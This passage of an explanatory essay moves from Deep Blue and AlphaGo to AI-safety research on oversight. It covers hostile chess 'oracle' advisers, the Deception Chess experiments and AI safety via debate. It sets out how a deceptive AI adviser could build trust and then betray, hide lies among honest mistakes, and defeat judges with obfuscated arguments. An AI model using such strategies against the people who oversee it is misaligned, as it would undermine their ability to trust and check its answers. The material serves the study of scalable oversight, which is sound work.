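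Kasparov told reporters after the match that he had made his mistake because the computer had played so brilliantly that he assumed it would have ruled out a perpetual check. Greengard told Foo that Kasparov would have suspected that a human opponent had miscalculated and tried the move, but he gave the computer the benefit of the doubt.

Kasparov's reasoning resembles that of Bob in the number game, who ruled out 4 because Ann would have made a different announcement if the number had been 4. Bob's inference is sound because Ann reasons perfectly, but Kasparov's would have been sound only if Deep Blue never overlooked a draw.

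Kasparov also had no points to gain by resigning. A draw was worth half a point and a loss was worth nothing, so even a one per cent chance of a draw justified moving the queen. The resignation was therefore his own error. The full analysis was hard, but he needed only to consider the move, and when his team pointed it out over lunch, he could follow the idea in his head. If he had drawn the game and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3.

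### Why a blunder after a brilliant move looked like cheating

The news that Deep Blue had allowed a draw made Kasparov more suspicious. He could not understand how a machine that found Be4 could then miss what he called a simple perpetual check. Greengard asked how anything could "play like God, then play like an idiot in the same game".

A grandmaster good enough to play Be4 hardly ever overlooks a series of checks, although Schaeffer and Plaat point out that Kasparov had just overlooked the same series himself. Secret human help would explain why Deep Blue played Be4 and then missed the checks, since a grandmaster could have chosen Be4 on move 37 and left the machine to play move 45 alone.

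Some invented numbers illustrate how much this could sway a reasonable person. Suppose Kasparov began with a 1 per cent suspicion of cheating, and thought that a machine with human help would combine such brilliance with such blindness in one game out of ten, but an unaided machine in only one out of a thousand. The likelihood ratio is then 100, and his suspicion should rise to about 50 per cent. If an unaided machine also does this in one game out of ten, the ratio is 1 and his suspicion should stay at 1 per cent.

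The second assumption is closer to the truth, because of how a chess program searches. It tries its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on to a certain depth, measured in plies (a ply is a single move by one side). It then scores the resulting positions with a formula that counts material and weighs features such as king safety. An event one ply beyond the depth limit has no effect on the score.

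Perpetual check is especially hard to evaluate. If the search stops while the checks are still going on, the formula counts White's extra bishop and scores the position as a large advantage for White, even though White can't win. The damage to White's position from grabbing pawns at move 37 appeared sooner, within the depth that Deep Blue could search. Schaeffer and Plaat estimated that the draw was only a few plies too deep, and noted that Deep Blue had also missed a draw in game 1 because its search was a few plies too short.

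The log, the computer's record of its calculations, supports this. Albert Silver's *Komodo 8* (2014) reprints the part covering the rook's move to a6.

| Depth in the log | Score for White, in pawns | Seconds used | Reply expected from Kasparov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.58 | 34 | Exchange queens |
| 11 | 1.56 | 99 | Exchange queens |
| 12 | 1.62 | 192 | Exchange queens |

By Hyatt's reading of the notation, the chess chips searched six plies beyond these depths, so the last line means 18 plies, or nine moves by each side. The depth varied because the program followed some forcing lines further than others, but it always had a limit. The score held steady here, so Deep Blue moved after its usual three minutes or so, without the extra search that a falling score had set off at move 37.

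The Independent reported that C. J. Tan, the leader of IBM's team, came on stage during game 3 to describe a further test. The team had entered the queen's move to e3 into Deep Blue, and after several minutes the machine evaluated the position as a draw. Because that move was already on the board, the search started further along the right line and could reach the end of it.

### What the logs could prove

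Kasparov asked for printouts of Deep Blue's calculations during the match, and IBM refused. At the closing press conference, a reporter asked whether he was accusing the company of cheating, and he answered that he had "no idea what's happening behind the curtain". Tan said the logs would soon appear in suitable journals. Two weeks later, Kasparov wrote in *Time* that he still had not received the complete printouts. IBM turned down a rematch and took the machine apart. It put the logs on its website in 2000, after decommissioning the computer (The Conversation, *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, 2017).

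The argument was still going in 2015, when Joel Benjamin commented under Albert Silver's article. He said that in the logs, the machine's preferred line just before each move began with the move it then played. He also said that he had received copies of the logs in 1997 and that Kasparov had seen them immediately after the match. That last claim is hard to reconcile with what Kasparov wrote in *Time*, unless Kasparov had seen only some of the logs.

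A reader replied that IBM could have altered the logs before publishing them, and that only a public demonstration on the original machine would have settled the matter. Benjamin attributed IBM's conduct to indifference. He wrote that the company had finished with chess and that only conspiracy theorists cared about the logs, and he asked why IBM should "have to prove a negative."

Iraq faced a similar demand when it was asked to prove that it had no weapons, but it had destroyed its stocks without keeping proper records. IBM had both the records and the machine, so it could have given a neutral official a sealed copy of each game's log before anyone knew which moves would be disputed. A log handed over on the day of the game is good evidence because nobody has had time to invent 15 minutes of plausible calculation. The same log published three years later is weaker evidence, but it still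 has some value because a forger would have had to produce figures that programmers could study for decades.

The demonstration that the reader wanted might have misled people. A successful repeat would have cleared IBM, but if Hyatt is right that small differences in search time decide between the two moves, Deep Blue could have chosen the queen move on a second try even if IBM had not cheated.

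IBM's secrecy during the match is weak evidence of cheating. Kasparov could have used the printouts to learn how Deep Blue evaluated positions while he still had games to play against it, so an honest team would probably have withheld them too. The long delay in releasing them after the match is harder to excuse, and several readers found it suspicious because IBM's share price had risen with the victory. Another reader, Frits Fritschy, had little respect for IBM's morals but still thought cheating unlikely. He argued that IBM was already getting its publicity and could have tried again the next year if it lost, and that anyone who knew about the cheating could have earned money by revealing it.

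### Kasparov's retraction

For years, when people asked whether Deep Blue had cheated, Kasparov answered "I don't know". In his book *Deep Thinking* (2017), he wrote that after twenty years of reflection and analysis his answer was now "no" (quoted in Schaeffer, 2017, *Kasparov Thinks Deeply about His Battle with a Machine*). He was still angry that IBM had refused a rematch.

In a passage that a contributor copied into the forum thread, Kasparov wrote that he had been wrong and owed the Deep Blue team an apology. His reason was the performance of later chess programs, not the logs. Within five years of the match, he wrote, commercial programs on ordinary servers could reproduce all of Deep Blue's best moves, and the program on his laptop now came to prefer Be4 in less than ten seconds. Learning that machines do play such moves removed most of his reason for suspecting that a person had chosen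 them.

### AlphaGo's move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, next to one of Lee's. Players were traditionally taught that a stone so far from the edge at that stage gives away too much territory along the side, and commentators first thought the move was a mistake.

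AlphaGo included a network trained to predict human players' moves, which estimated the chance of a person choosing that point at about one in ten thousand. This figure measures how unusual the move was, which the commentators had also noticed, but not how good it was. Lee thought for more than ten minutes before he replied. The stone later proved well placed, and he resigned after 211 moves. Kasparov and the Go commentators had both judged a program by the habits of the players they knew. Kasparov suspected a person behind Be4 because it looked too good for a machine, and the commentators suspected an error because no strong player would have made AlphaGo's move.

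AlphaGo won the match 4–1, and the game it lost came three days after move 37. In that game, the program had not prepared for Lee's 78th move and made a serious mistake in reply. It still estimated its chances of winning at about 70 per cent at that point, and that estimate collapsed only around move 87.

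## Chess advisers who may want the player to lose

A chess player who takes advice from a stronger program may not know which side the program is on, and a weak player can easily mistake a terrible move for a brilliant one. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021) proposed building helpful and hostile chess advisers to see how well a player could cope. Confining very capable AI to answering questions, as an "oracle", might make it safer, because a system with harmful aims could do damage only through its answers. People would still have to decide which answers to trust. Chess offers a harmless way to practise this, because chess programs already play far better than any human.

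In the proposed game, the player faces an opponent of about equal strength and gets a message from one adviser before every move. Chance decides at the start whether the adviser wants the player to win or to lose. The player knows the probabilities but not which kind of adviser they have, and a hostile adviser is likely enough that the player would do better to ignore every message than to obey them all.

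The player, the opponent and both kinds of adviser would at first be programs, because training takes millions of games. They would learn by playing, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did, starting with only the rules of chess. In 2017 AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then the strongest program, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. The advisers would have more computing power than the player. The opponent would train separately, so that it never learned to exploit the advisers' presence. People could later replace the program as the player.

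The researchers would test whether the player was listening by having it choose a move before it saw the message, then letting it switch only to a move the adviser had suggested. They most want to know how likely a friendly adviser must be before the player considers the advice at all. A threshold of 40 per cent would make oracles look less useful than one of 20 per cent would.

Some situations would make a poor test because the player should follow even an adviser who is probably hostile. A player whose position is nearly lost has little left to lose by doing so. Miller and colleagues' 2020 draft gives a simpler example, in which a prize lies behind one of *N* doors and only the adviser knows which. The player should follow the adviser's suggestion whenever the chance that the adviser is a friend is above 1/*N*. With ten doors and a 15 per cent chance of a friend, the suggested door has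 a 15 per cent chance of hiding the prize, and each of the others has about 9 per cent.

### Why hostile advice is often good

A hostile adviser that told the player to give away a queen would immediately lose all influence. It has to give sensible advice until a position arises where a bad move looks good and the opponent can punish the mistake a few moves later.

Miller and colleagues point out that giving good suggestions before a bad one is risky for the adviser. Each good suggestion improves the player's position, perhaps until the player can win without help. If the opponent then fails to punish the bad move, the player may notice what was wrong with it and stop listening. The adviser also has to understand people, not just chess, because whether a move looks good depends on the player. Researchers have already adapted AlphaZero to predict human moves, and the adapted version has had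 some success predicting when people will make serious mistakes.

The best move in a position can look bizarre, and a player who can't follow the reasons for it can't tell whether the adviser is more skilled or is sabotaging them. A friendly adviser may therefore do better to suggest a weaker move that the player understands. Suppose the player's own move wins half the time. The best move wins 80 per cent of the time, but the player would trust it enough to play it only 30 per cent of the time. A plainer move wins 70 per cent of the time, and the player would play it 90 per cent of the time. Suggesting the best move gives the player a 59 per cent chance of winning, while suggesting the plainer one gives 68 per cent.

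How much harm an adviser can do depends on what the player can check. Miller and colleagues imagine a player who chooses inputs to a mathematical function and earns its output. If the player can easily calculate any output, a hostile adviser can only waste a little time. If the player can calculate the outputs for only some inputs, a friendly adviser will probably look for the best answer among those. The problem is hardest when the player can only estimate the outputs, because advice from either kind of adviser will look good but is likely to be much better or much worse than it looks.

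An adviser's reassurances don't help the player, because a hostile adviser can say anything that a friendly one can (game theorists call such statements "cheap talk"). Miller and colleagues also suggest giving the player both advisers at once and letting them argue, much as in proposals for debate between AI systems.

### When good advice proves friendship

A friend who can't win trust with words must do something that an enemy would not or could not do. Miller and colleagues describe a game that allows this. The player opens two doors, one after the other, and keeps whatever is behind them. One door hides a large prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. The adviser suggests a door before each choice.

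A friendly adviser begins by pointing to the great prize. A hostile one won't copy this, because the most it could gain from the player's trust is to keep the player away from the small prize. The player should therefore follow the next suggestion only if the first one led to the great prize. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, because the player can tell the two types of adviser apart by their behavior. It exists only if the adviser is likely enough to be friendly at the start.

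Now suppose one door also hides a trap. It goes off only if the player opens that door second, and it does far more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile adviser would let the player have the great prize to win trust for the second choice. An enemy would do whatever a friend would do to earn that trust, so finding the great prize is no longer evidence that the adviser is a friend.

Economists studied this problem long before anyone proposed chess oracles. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser becomes credible by giving accurate and valuable information over time, and in some situations can then benefit from exploiting that reputation.

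A small example with invented stakes shows when an enemy adviser should wait. A player faces two decisions, each between a good move that gains the stake and a bad move that loses it, and can't tell which is which. The stake is 1 in the first decision and 5 in the second. The player gives the adviser a 60 per cent chance of being a friend, and sees the result of the first decision before making the second.

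| Enemy's plan | First decision | Second decision | Player's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie at once | −1 | 0 on average, because the player now ignores the adviser | −1 |
| Tell the truth, then lie | +1 | −5 | −4 |

The enemy does more damage by waiting, so it tells the truth at first, just as a friend would. The player's good result on the first decision is therefore equally likely with either adviser, a likelihood ratio of 1, and the chance that the adviser is a friend stays at 60 per cent. Trusting the adviser is still reasonable, because a friend brings a gain of 6 and an enemy a loss of 4, for an average gain of 2.

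If both stakes were 1, an enemy that waited would do no damage overall, because its early help would cancel its later harm. So it would lie at once, and a good first result would prove that the adviser was a friend. In this game, an enemy does more damage by waiting only if the second stake is more than twice the first.

### The first game of Deception Chess

In the autumn of 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, suggested testing whether a chess player would play better with advice from three human experts, two of whom were lying. He wanted to know whether people could use AI to help make AI safe when they could not be sure its work was accurate. Zane (2023), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, recruited volunteers and described the first game in *Deception Chess*.

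The player was meant to be weaker than the opponent, and the opponent weaker than the advisers. The advisers could not use chess engines. Alex, the player, played at roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's rating scale, and the advisers at about 1500 to 1600. On that scale, someone can expect to score about 98 per cent against a player 700 points weaker. The opponent was Komodo 12, a computer player that Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300, so Alex could expect to score only about 10 per cent without help.

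Zane was the honest adviser, and Adam Yedidia and a contributor called aphyer were the liars. Another person had assigned the roles at random and privately told each adviser their role. The game lasted about two and a half hours, and Alex and the advisers discussed the moves in a shared chat.

On move 17 Adam suggested pushing a pawn. Zane overlooked Black's reply and hardly objected, and the push was Alex's first big mistake. On move 21 Zane recommended an aggressive queen move. Aphyer secretly agreed that it was best, so he argued against it, warning that the queen might get trapped and that Zane was probably plotting to help Black. Alex believed him and chose a quieter move.

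Analysis with a chess engine later showed that Black could have trapped the queen. Zane had made an honest error, and aphyer's bluff was true by accident, like Ibbieta's answer about the cemetery. Aphyer had tried to sabotage Alex but instead saved him from a blunder that might have lost the game.

Alex won the game, but he then gave a 70 per cent chance that aphyer was the honest adviser.

Alex concentrated on judging moves rather than people. He avoided positions that looked risky, noted who had recommended moves that led to trouble, and took unanimous advice as a strong sign that a move was good. Relying on unanimous advice makes sense when one of the three advisers is certain to be honest, because that adviser must have recommended the move too. It fails only when the honest adviser is wrong. Alex also found it much easier to compare the suggested moves than to think of good ones himself,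 and felt he was playing better than usual.

Alex's win is weak evidence that a player can resist deception, because he faced little of it. Aphyer had followed the strategy that Sobel described, planning to build trust by being almost entirely honest and then betray Alex later. Alex did come to trust him. At one point Adam and Zane recommended one move, aphyer casually mentioned another, and Alex played aphyer's without asking anyone else about it. But Komodo played much worse than aphyer expected and collapsed after move 25, before aphyer had used that trust to do any real damage. Aphyer thought he could probably have sabotaged Alex if the game had lasted another fifteen moves.

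Adam discovered a different problem with lying. He suggested a king move that everybody else disliked, and felt he couldn't withdraw it, because an honest adviser would have known that the other two were lying and would not have let them change his mind.

Zane later wondered whether complete honesty had been a mistake. On move 30, Zane had recommended a pawn push into a simpler ending that Zane thought was winning, but the push looked like a sacrifice and nobody trusted it. An adviser who cared only about Alex's result might have kept quiet about moves like that. One reader suggested a more open approach, in which the adviser names the best move, admits that it looks suspicious, and recommends a safer one as a hedge.

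### The second game and the objections

Zane organised only one more game. Max Thibodeaux, who was new to chess, played Komodo 10, whose 1400 rating Zane considered inflated. His advisers, all rated about 1900 on Chess.com, were Conor Bekaert, who was honest, and Blake Young and Henri Lemoine, who were not.

On move 22, Blake encouraged Max to capture a rook, while Conor insisted this was a horrible blunder. Max was running short of time and took the rook immediately. White's queen then captured his queen, and White checkmated him on move 34.

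After the game, Max said he was sure Blake had been lying. He hadn't realised there were two liars, but when Zane told him, he named Henri as the second with 90 per cent confidence. Both answers were right, but Max had lost, whereas Alex had won despite trusting a liar most. Knowing who is lying helps only if the player has time to act on it and another adviser's move to play instead.

The wider gap in skill seemed to help the liars. The advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead with Max, so they relied on general principles, and Conor found it harder to defend his suggestions that way.

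Max also had trouble with chess notation, the letters and numbers that identify moves. On move 15 the advisers suggested advancing one pawn, and he advanced the pawn next to it. A similar misunderstanding may have affected his second move. Zane treated this as a flaw in the experiment, but one commenter argued that people who take advice from AI will also be confused about basic matters, and that good advisers should notice and explain. Another commenter replied that a beginner who keeps misreading the notation would lose even if all three advisers were honest.

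A volunteer had already proposed settling such questions by having the same player also play some games with three honest advisers. Without those games, nobody can say how much of Max's defeat was due to deception. Even Alex's win and Max's loss are hard to compare, because the two games had different players, opponents and advisers.

Other readers thought the players could catch lying advisers by making them prove their claims on the board. If two advisers disagree about a move, they can play the game out from that position, and the player can copy whichever side wins. A liar could then win the argument only by finding good moves. But this takes a lot of time, and it works because a chess game soon produces a result.

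Results from a related task suggest that a grandmaster would not consistently spot the liars, contrary to one volunteer's prediction. The grandmaster and researcher David Smerdon asked people to spot the cheats in seven unrelated games. Even players with more than ten years' experience were right only 58 per cent of the time, according to the Chess.com article *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals*. Fabiano Caruana, one of the best players in the world, got three out of seven. An adviser's habits might be easier to judge over a whole game, but a grandmaster's advisers would also be better at hiding them.

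### Questioning two advisers about one position

Willis (2023), in *AI debate*, tried a shorter format, in which readers judged a single position and read advice from two imaginary AI advisers. Willis wrote all the advice himself in advance, and readers could not ask questions. In one position, the honest adviser recommended offering an exchange of queens, and the deceptive one recommended capturing the queen at once.

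A reader rated about 1450 on Chess.com first agreed with the honest adviser, but switched to the liar's move because the honest adviser's argument relied on a line of play too long for the reader to check, which made it seem deceptive. A much stronger player, rated 2100 by the US Chess Federation, also preferred the liar's move, though Willis admitted that the two moves were close in strength. Another reader chose the better move because it looked unnatural, and guessed that Willis had found it with a computer. Willis replied that he had adapted the position from a problem in the book *Strategic Chess Exercises*.

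In the other position, readers could question both advisers. The honest one recommended advancing a pawn one square, which an engine scored as an advantage of two pawns. The liar recommended advancing it two squares, which left the player two pawns worse off. One reader asked about several lines and pretended to be ready to ignore both advisers to see how they would react, but ended up 75 per cent confident in the liar.

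The liar's move was weak because the opponent could capture another pawn. The liar had brought up that capture at the start and given a plausible reason why it would fail, so the reader never asked the honest adviser about it. Afterwards the reader admitted they had been far too confident, and could not see why the capture worked even with an engine's help.

Willis's readers were judging a human's idea of how an AI might argue. Willis also knew both sides' answers, so the readers could not really use one adviser to test the other. A reader of Zane's report suggested replacing everyone in Deception Chess with language models that had access to chess engines. That would allow many more games, but the games would no longer measure how well people judge advice.

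### Honest mistakes as cover for lies

Zane, the honest adviser in the first game, made mistakes that made the liars harder to catch. One was recommending a queen move that might have lost the game, so bad advice did not prove that an adviser was lying.

Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to advisers who can be honestly mistaken. They had in mind company insiders and financial gurus who have better information than the public and whose announcements move prices. When an announcement turns out to be false, investors can't tell whether the adviser lied or was mistaken, so a dishonest adviser can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding out.

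Suppose an honest adviser answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong 20 per cent of the time, while a hostile adviser is equally well informed but inverts a quarter of its answers. The hostile adviser is wrong when it passes on a mistaken answer or inverts a correct one, so its error rate is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 80%, or 35 per cent. A player who knows these rates should multiply the odds that the adviser is hostile by 35/20, or 1.75, after each wrong answer, and by 65/80, or about 0.81, after each right one. The table starts from even odds.

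| Wrong answers out of ten | Probability if the adviser is honest | Probability if the adviser is hostile | Odds of hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 1% | 0.13 to 1 |
| 1 | 27% | 7% | 0.27 to 1 |
| 2 | 30% | 18% | 0.58 to 1 |
| 3 | 20% | 25% | 1.25 to 1 |
| 4 | 9% | 24% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 5 | 3% | 15% | 5.8 to 1 |

Three wrong answers in ten favour hostility by only 1.25 to 1. The player needs about 50 answers on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 that a hostile adviser is hostile, and slightly more to reach the same odds that an honest one is honest. If honest advisers never made mistakes, a single wrong answer would be enough to show hostility, and this hostile adviser would give one within four answers on average.

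A hostile adviser can last longer by lying less. In the next table, the player again knows what error rate to look for. "Extra" wrong answers are those beyond the number an honest adviser would give.

| Share of answers inverted | Error rate | Average number of answers to reach 20 to 1 | Extra wrong answers by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 5 | 3 |
| Half | 50% | 15 | 4.5 |
| A quarter | 35% | 50 | 7.5 |
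| A tenth | 26% | 300 | 18 |

The adviser that lies least does the most damage before the player catches it, but only if the player asks for hundreds of answers. In a chess game with 40 pieces of advice, inverting a tenth of them adds two or three wrong answers. Inverting a quarter adds six and gives the adviser about an even chance of finishing the game before the odds reach 20 to 1. Aphyer had to make this sort of choice without knowing how long the game would last.

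These figures also treat every mistake as equally harmful. A hostile adviser could give honest advice except when a mistake would lose the game, and one lie might then be enough.

### Advice whose outcome nobody sees

A track record includes only the advice whose results the player can observe. Camara and Dupuis give the example of Sarah, who advises Jamal not to invest in Rajeev's start-up. If Jamal takes her advice and nobody else funds the company, he will never learn whether it would have made money.

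Aphyer's warning about the queen had the same effect. Alex made a different move, so nobody could tell from the game whether Black would have trapped the queen. By his own account, aphyer was raising worries that nobody could disprove, and they made Alex trust him more. A liar can exploit this by warning people away from good options. A listener who obeys gives up the good option and also loses the chance to see that the warning was false.

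Finding a hostile adviser takes even longer when some outcomes are missing. If only half of the answers can be judged, the player needs 100 answers to get the 50 judged ones required in the example. The player can also look for contradictions without waiting for outcomes, as consistency tests of AI systems do, though a careful liar may not contradict itself.

### Judging an adviser by agreement

When people can't check an adviser's answers, they often compare them with their own. This can lead them to reject good advice even when nobody is lying. *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice* reports an experiment in which tournament players evaluated positions from past games, saw an adviser's answers, and could then change their own. After high-quality advice, the rate of correct answers rose by 9.6 points in both groups, from 41.2 to 50.8 per cent for the stronger players and from 32.9 to 42.5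 per cent for the weaker ones. If they had followed the advice whenever it was worthwhile on average, the stronger players would have gained 22 points and the weaker ones 30, so the weaker players lost more by keeping their own answers.

Some of this may be the self-favouring bias that Cowen and Hanson describe. But Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) that even a perfectly rational listener will think less of a source for disagreeing. Listeners think their own beliefs are probably true, and a well-informed source is usually right, so they expect such a source to agree with them.

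Suppose a player is 80 per cent sure that a move is safe. The adviser is equally likely to be an expert, who is right 95 per cent of the time, or a dabbler, who is right 60 per cent of the time. Either would be honest. From the player's point of view, the probability that an expert would call the move unsafe is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95, or 23 per cent. For a dabbler, the probability is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 44 per cent.

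| Adviser's answer | Chance that the adviser is an expert | Chance that the move is safe |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 80% |
| "Safe" | 58% | 93% |
| "Unsafe" | 34% | 54% |

A player who hears "unsafe" should become less confident in both the adviser and the move. This differs from the reasoning Elga called absurd, because the player's confidence in the move falls too.

If the player thinks a move is safe but it is really unsafe, an expert will nearly always say so, and the player will mark the expert down. A dabbler will wrongly call the move safe 40 per cent of the time and gain credit for it. Because the player is wrong about the move, they end up, on average, giving a real expert a 36 per cent chance of being an expert and a dabbler a 44 per cent chance. Over many questions, a player who is usually right will still tend to recognise experts, since experts agree with the player more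 often than dabblers do. But agreement is misleading on the questions the player gets wrong, where an expert's help would be most valuable.

Gentzkow and Shapiro used this result to explain bias in the news. A newspaper that wants a reputation for accuracy has a reason to slant its reports towards what its readers already believe, even if this leaves both the paper and its readers worse off. A friendly chess adviser is similarly tempted to recommend the move the player was already considering. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, the slant is smaller when readers later get independent evidence of the truth, because a source that told them what they wanted to hear then risks being shown to be wrong.

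## AI debaters who cannot find the flaw in an argument

A person who can't check one adviser's answer can ask a second adviser to attack it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems this way. Two systems receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which system said the most useful true things. One system's win is the other's loss. After training, a developer would use only the answers, without needing to run the debates.

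Neither debater has to lie, and both may give the same answer. Irving and colleagues hope that training will favour honesty because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They accept that this may be true only in some settings.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of objections and leaves out other considerations, such as the beaches. If both debaters raise their strongest objection each time, the judge only has to settle the last point.

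### Splitting a claim until the judge can check it

Debate could also let a judge test a claim that is too large to verify directly. There are 50,847,534 prime numbers below a billion. Suppose Alice says there are 50,847,535. Bob asks her for the count in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob identifies a wrong one. She then splits that half the same way. After 30 rounds they reach a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

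Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge with modest computing power could settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which includes working out who should win a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

They also ran a small experiment in which two programs saw a handwritten digit and a third program, the judge, saw only six of its pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. In the debates, one program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest program won 88.9 per cent of the time. It won only 74.4 per cent when the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. Neither program could lie about a pixel, so the judge always had some evidence it could trust.

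Bob can catch Alice's false count of primes because he knows the right count for every part of the range. He is in a much weaker position if he knows only that her conclusion is wrong.

### A thousand claims, one of them false

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests in which human debaters argued about physics problems before judges who knew less physics. The first judges, workers recruited online, often weren't attentive enough. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

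The debaters found several ways to cheat, and the researchers changed the rules to prevent this cheating. For example, a dishonest debater could say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Under the new rules, the opponent could question a teammate of that debater who had seen the debate only up to the ambiguous statement. If the teammate gave a different meaning, the opponent could show the judge the inconsistency.

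A dishonest debater could often support a false conclusion with a long argument in which neither side could find the wrong step. No change of rules solved this problem. Barnes and Christiano call this kind of argument an obfuscated argument and illustrate it with the factors of a large number.

Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, meaning that it has no factors except 1 and itself. Bob knows she is wrong, because quick tests can show that a number has other factors without finding them. One such test uses Fermat's theorem that dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by an odd prime *n* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 leaves 4, so Bob can tell that 15 isn't prime without knowing that its factors are 3 and 5. For a 600-digit number, finding the factors can be far harder than running the test.

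Suppose a number is the product of two large primes. Alice divides its possible factors into 1,000 ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. She needs to cover only the numbers up to the square root, so exactly one range contains a factor and 999 of her 1,000 claims are true. Bob doesn't know which claim is false. If he picks a range at random and the judge searches it, they have a one in a thousand chance of exposing the error.

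The table shows how little a judge learns from searches that find nothing. The judge starts at even odds and never searches the same range twice.

| Ranges searched without finding a factor | Chance of this if Alice is wrong | Probability that Alice is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 50.03% |
| 100 | 90% | 53% |
| 500 | 50% | 67% |
| 900 | 10% | 91% |
| 950 | 5% | 95% |

The judge has to search 950 ranges to reach odds of 20 to 1 that Alice is right, which is hardly easier than checking her whole argument. With a real 600-digit number, each range would contain about 10²⁹⁷ numbers, and Alice would have to split her claim about a hundred times before anyone could check a piece of it.

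Bob's admission that he can't find the flaw is therefore weak evidence that Alice is honest. As with the weapons inspections in Iraq, the value of a failed search depends on how likely it was to succeed if there was something to find. If Bob finds 90% of the flaws in short proofs, his failure to find one multiplies the odds that the proof is sound by 10, compared with 1.001 in the case of the 1,000 ranges.

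Bob doesn't help the judge by insisting that Alice's argument has a flaw he can't find. An honest Bob says, "One of these steps is wrong, but I don't know which," but a dishonest Bob could say the same thing about a sound proof. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward debaters who admit ignorance and show that it is justified, but here a judge can't easily tell whether it is.

### Lying about the conclusion but not the steps

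Alice may not know where the flaw is either. If she did, she would know a factor of the number. Barnes and Christiano give a general method for building such arguments, even in pure logic.

Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks another claim, A, that she thinks is as likely to be true as false. She then asserts "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, her first assertion is wrong and her second is true, because logicians count "if A, then F" as true whenever A is false. If A is true, her second assertion is wrong, because F is false. Exactly one of the two is wrong, and she doesn't know which. She can defend each assertion in the same way, using a new claim that she thinks is as likely to be true as false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 assertions, of which exactly one is wrong.

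Alice is bluffing about F, but she thinks each of the 1,024 steps has a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, so she is close to sincere about every step. Questioning her about any single step would reveal almost nothing. She also has no need to contradict herself, so the rule about questioning a teammate doesn't expose the bluff.

Barnes and Christiano wrote that they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and that these looked much like honest arguments. Two honest arguments they set out had about 30 steps each when less than half complete. At the points where the debaters finally disagreed, the largest gap was between probabilities of about 100 and 96 per cent. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a step to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

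They don't think the example with factors would fool a careful judge. An honest debater could explain that searching for factors is known to be hard, while mistakes in a short proof are easier to find. In physics, the honest debater may only have a feeling, based on solving many problems, that the opponent's approach is messy. That feeling may be reliable, but the debater can't prove this to a judge who hasn't solved them. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes replied that nobody had tested this systematically.

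### The prover–estimator protocol

One way to prevent obfuscation is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person can check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proposed a different remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice is the prover, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each of her steps is to be wrong, rather than find the flaw.

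1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into smaller ones.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they fit together. He might say, for example, that exactly one of them is false.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each smaller claim true or false, and this determines whether the larger claim comes out true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob's score is the opposite of hers.
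5. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, ideally the one where she thinks Bob is furthest from the truth, and they return to step 2.
6. In the last round, human judgement replaces the random draw.

Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer. The stakes rise with each round, so Bob loses more when Alice exposes a false estimate than he had gained from it.

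In the factoring example, Bob knows the number isn't prime, so he gives Alice's claim a probability of zero. He then says that exactly one range contains a factor, and gives each range a 99.9 per cent chance of containing none. These estimates are consistent because every random draw produces one bad range, which makes the whole claim false.

Alice gains on average only if she can find a range where she can predict whether 99.9 per cent is too low or too high. If she picks a range at random and says the figure is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other. Her average gain is zero, as it is if she says the figure is too high. Bob wins without knowing where the factor is, because Alice doesn't know either.

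The example simplifies by having Alice split the range into 1,000 pieces at once. She would have to halve it ten times instead, because Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims in a round.

### What the protocol guarantees and assumes

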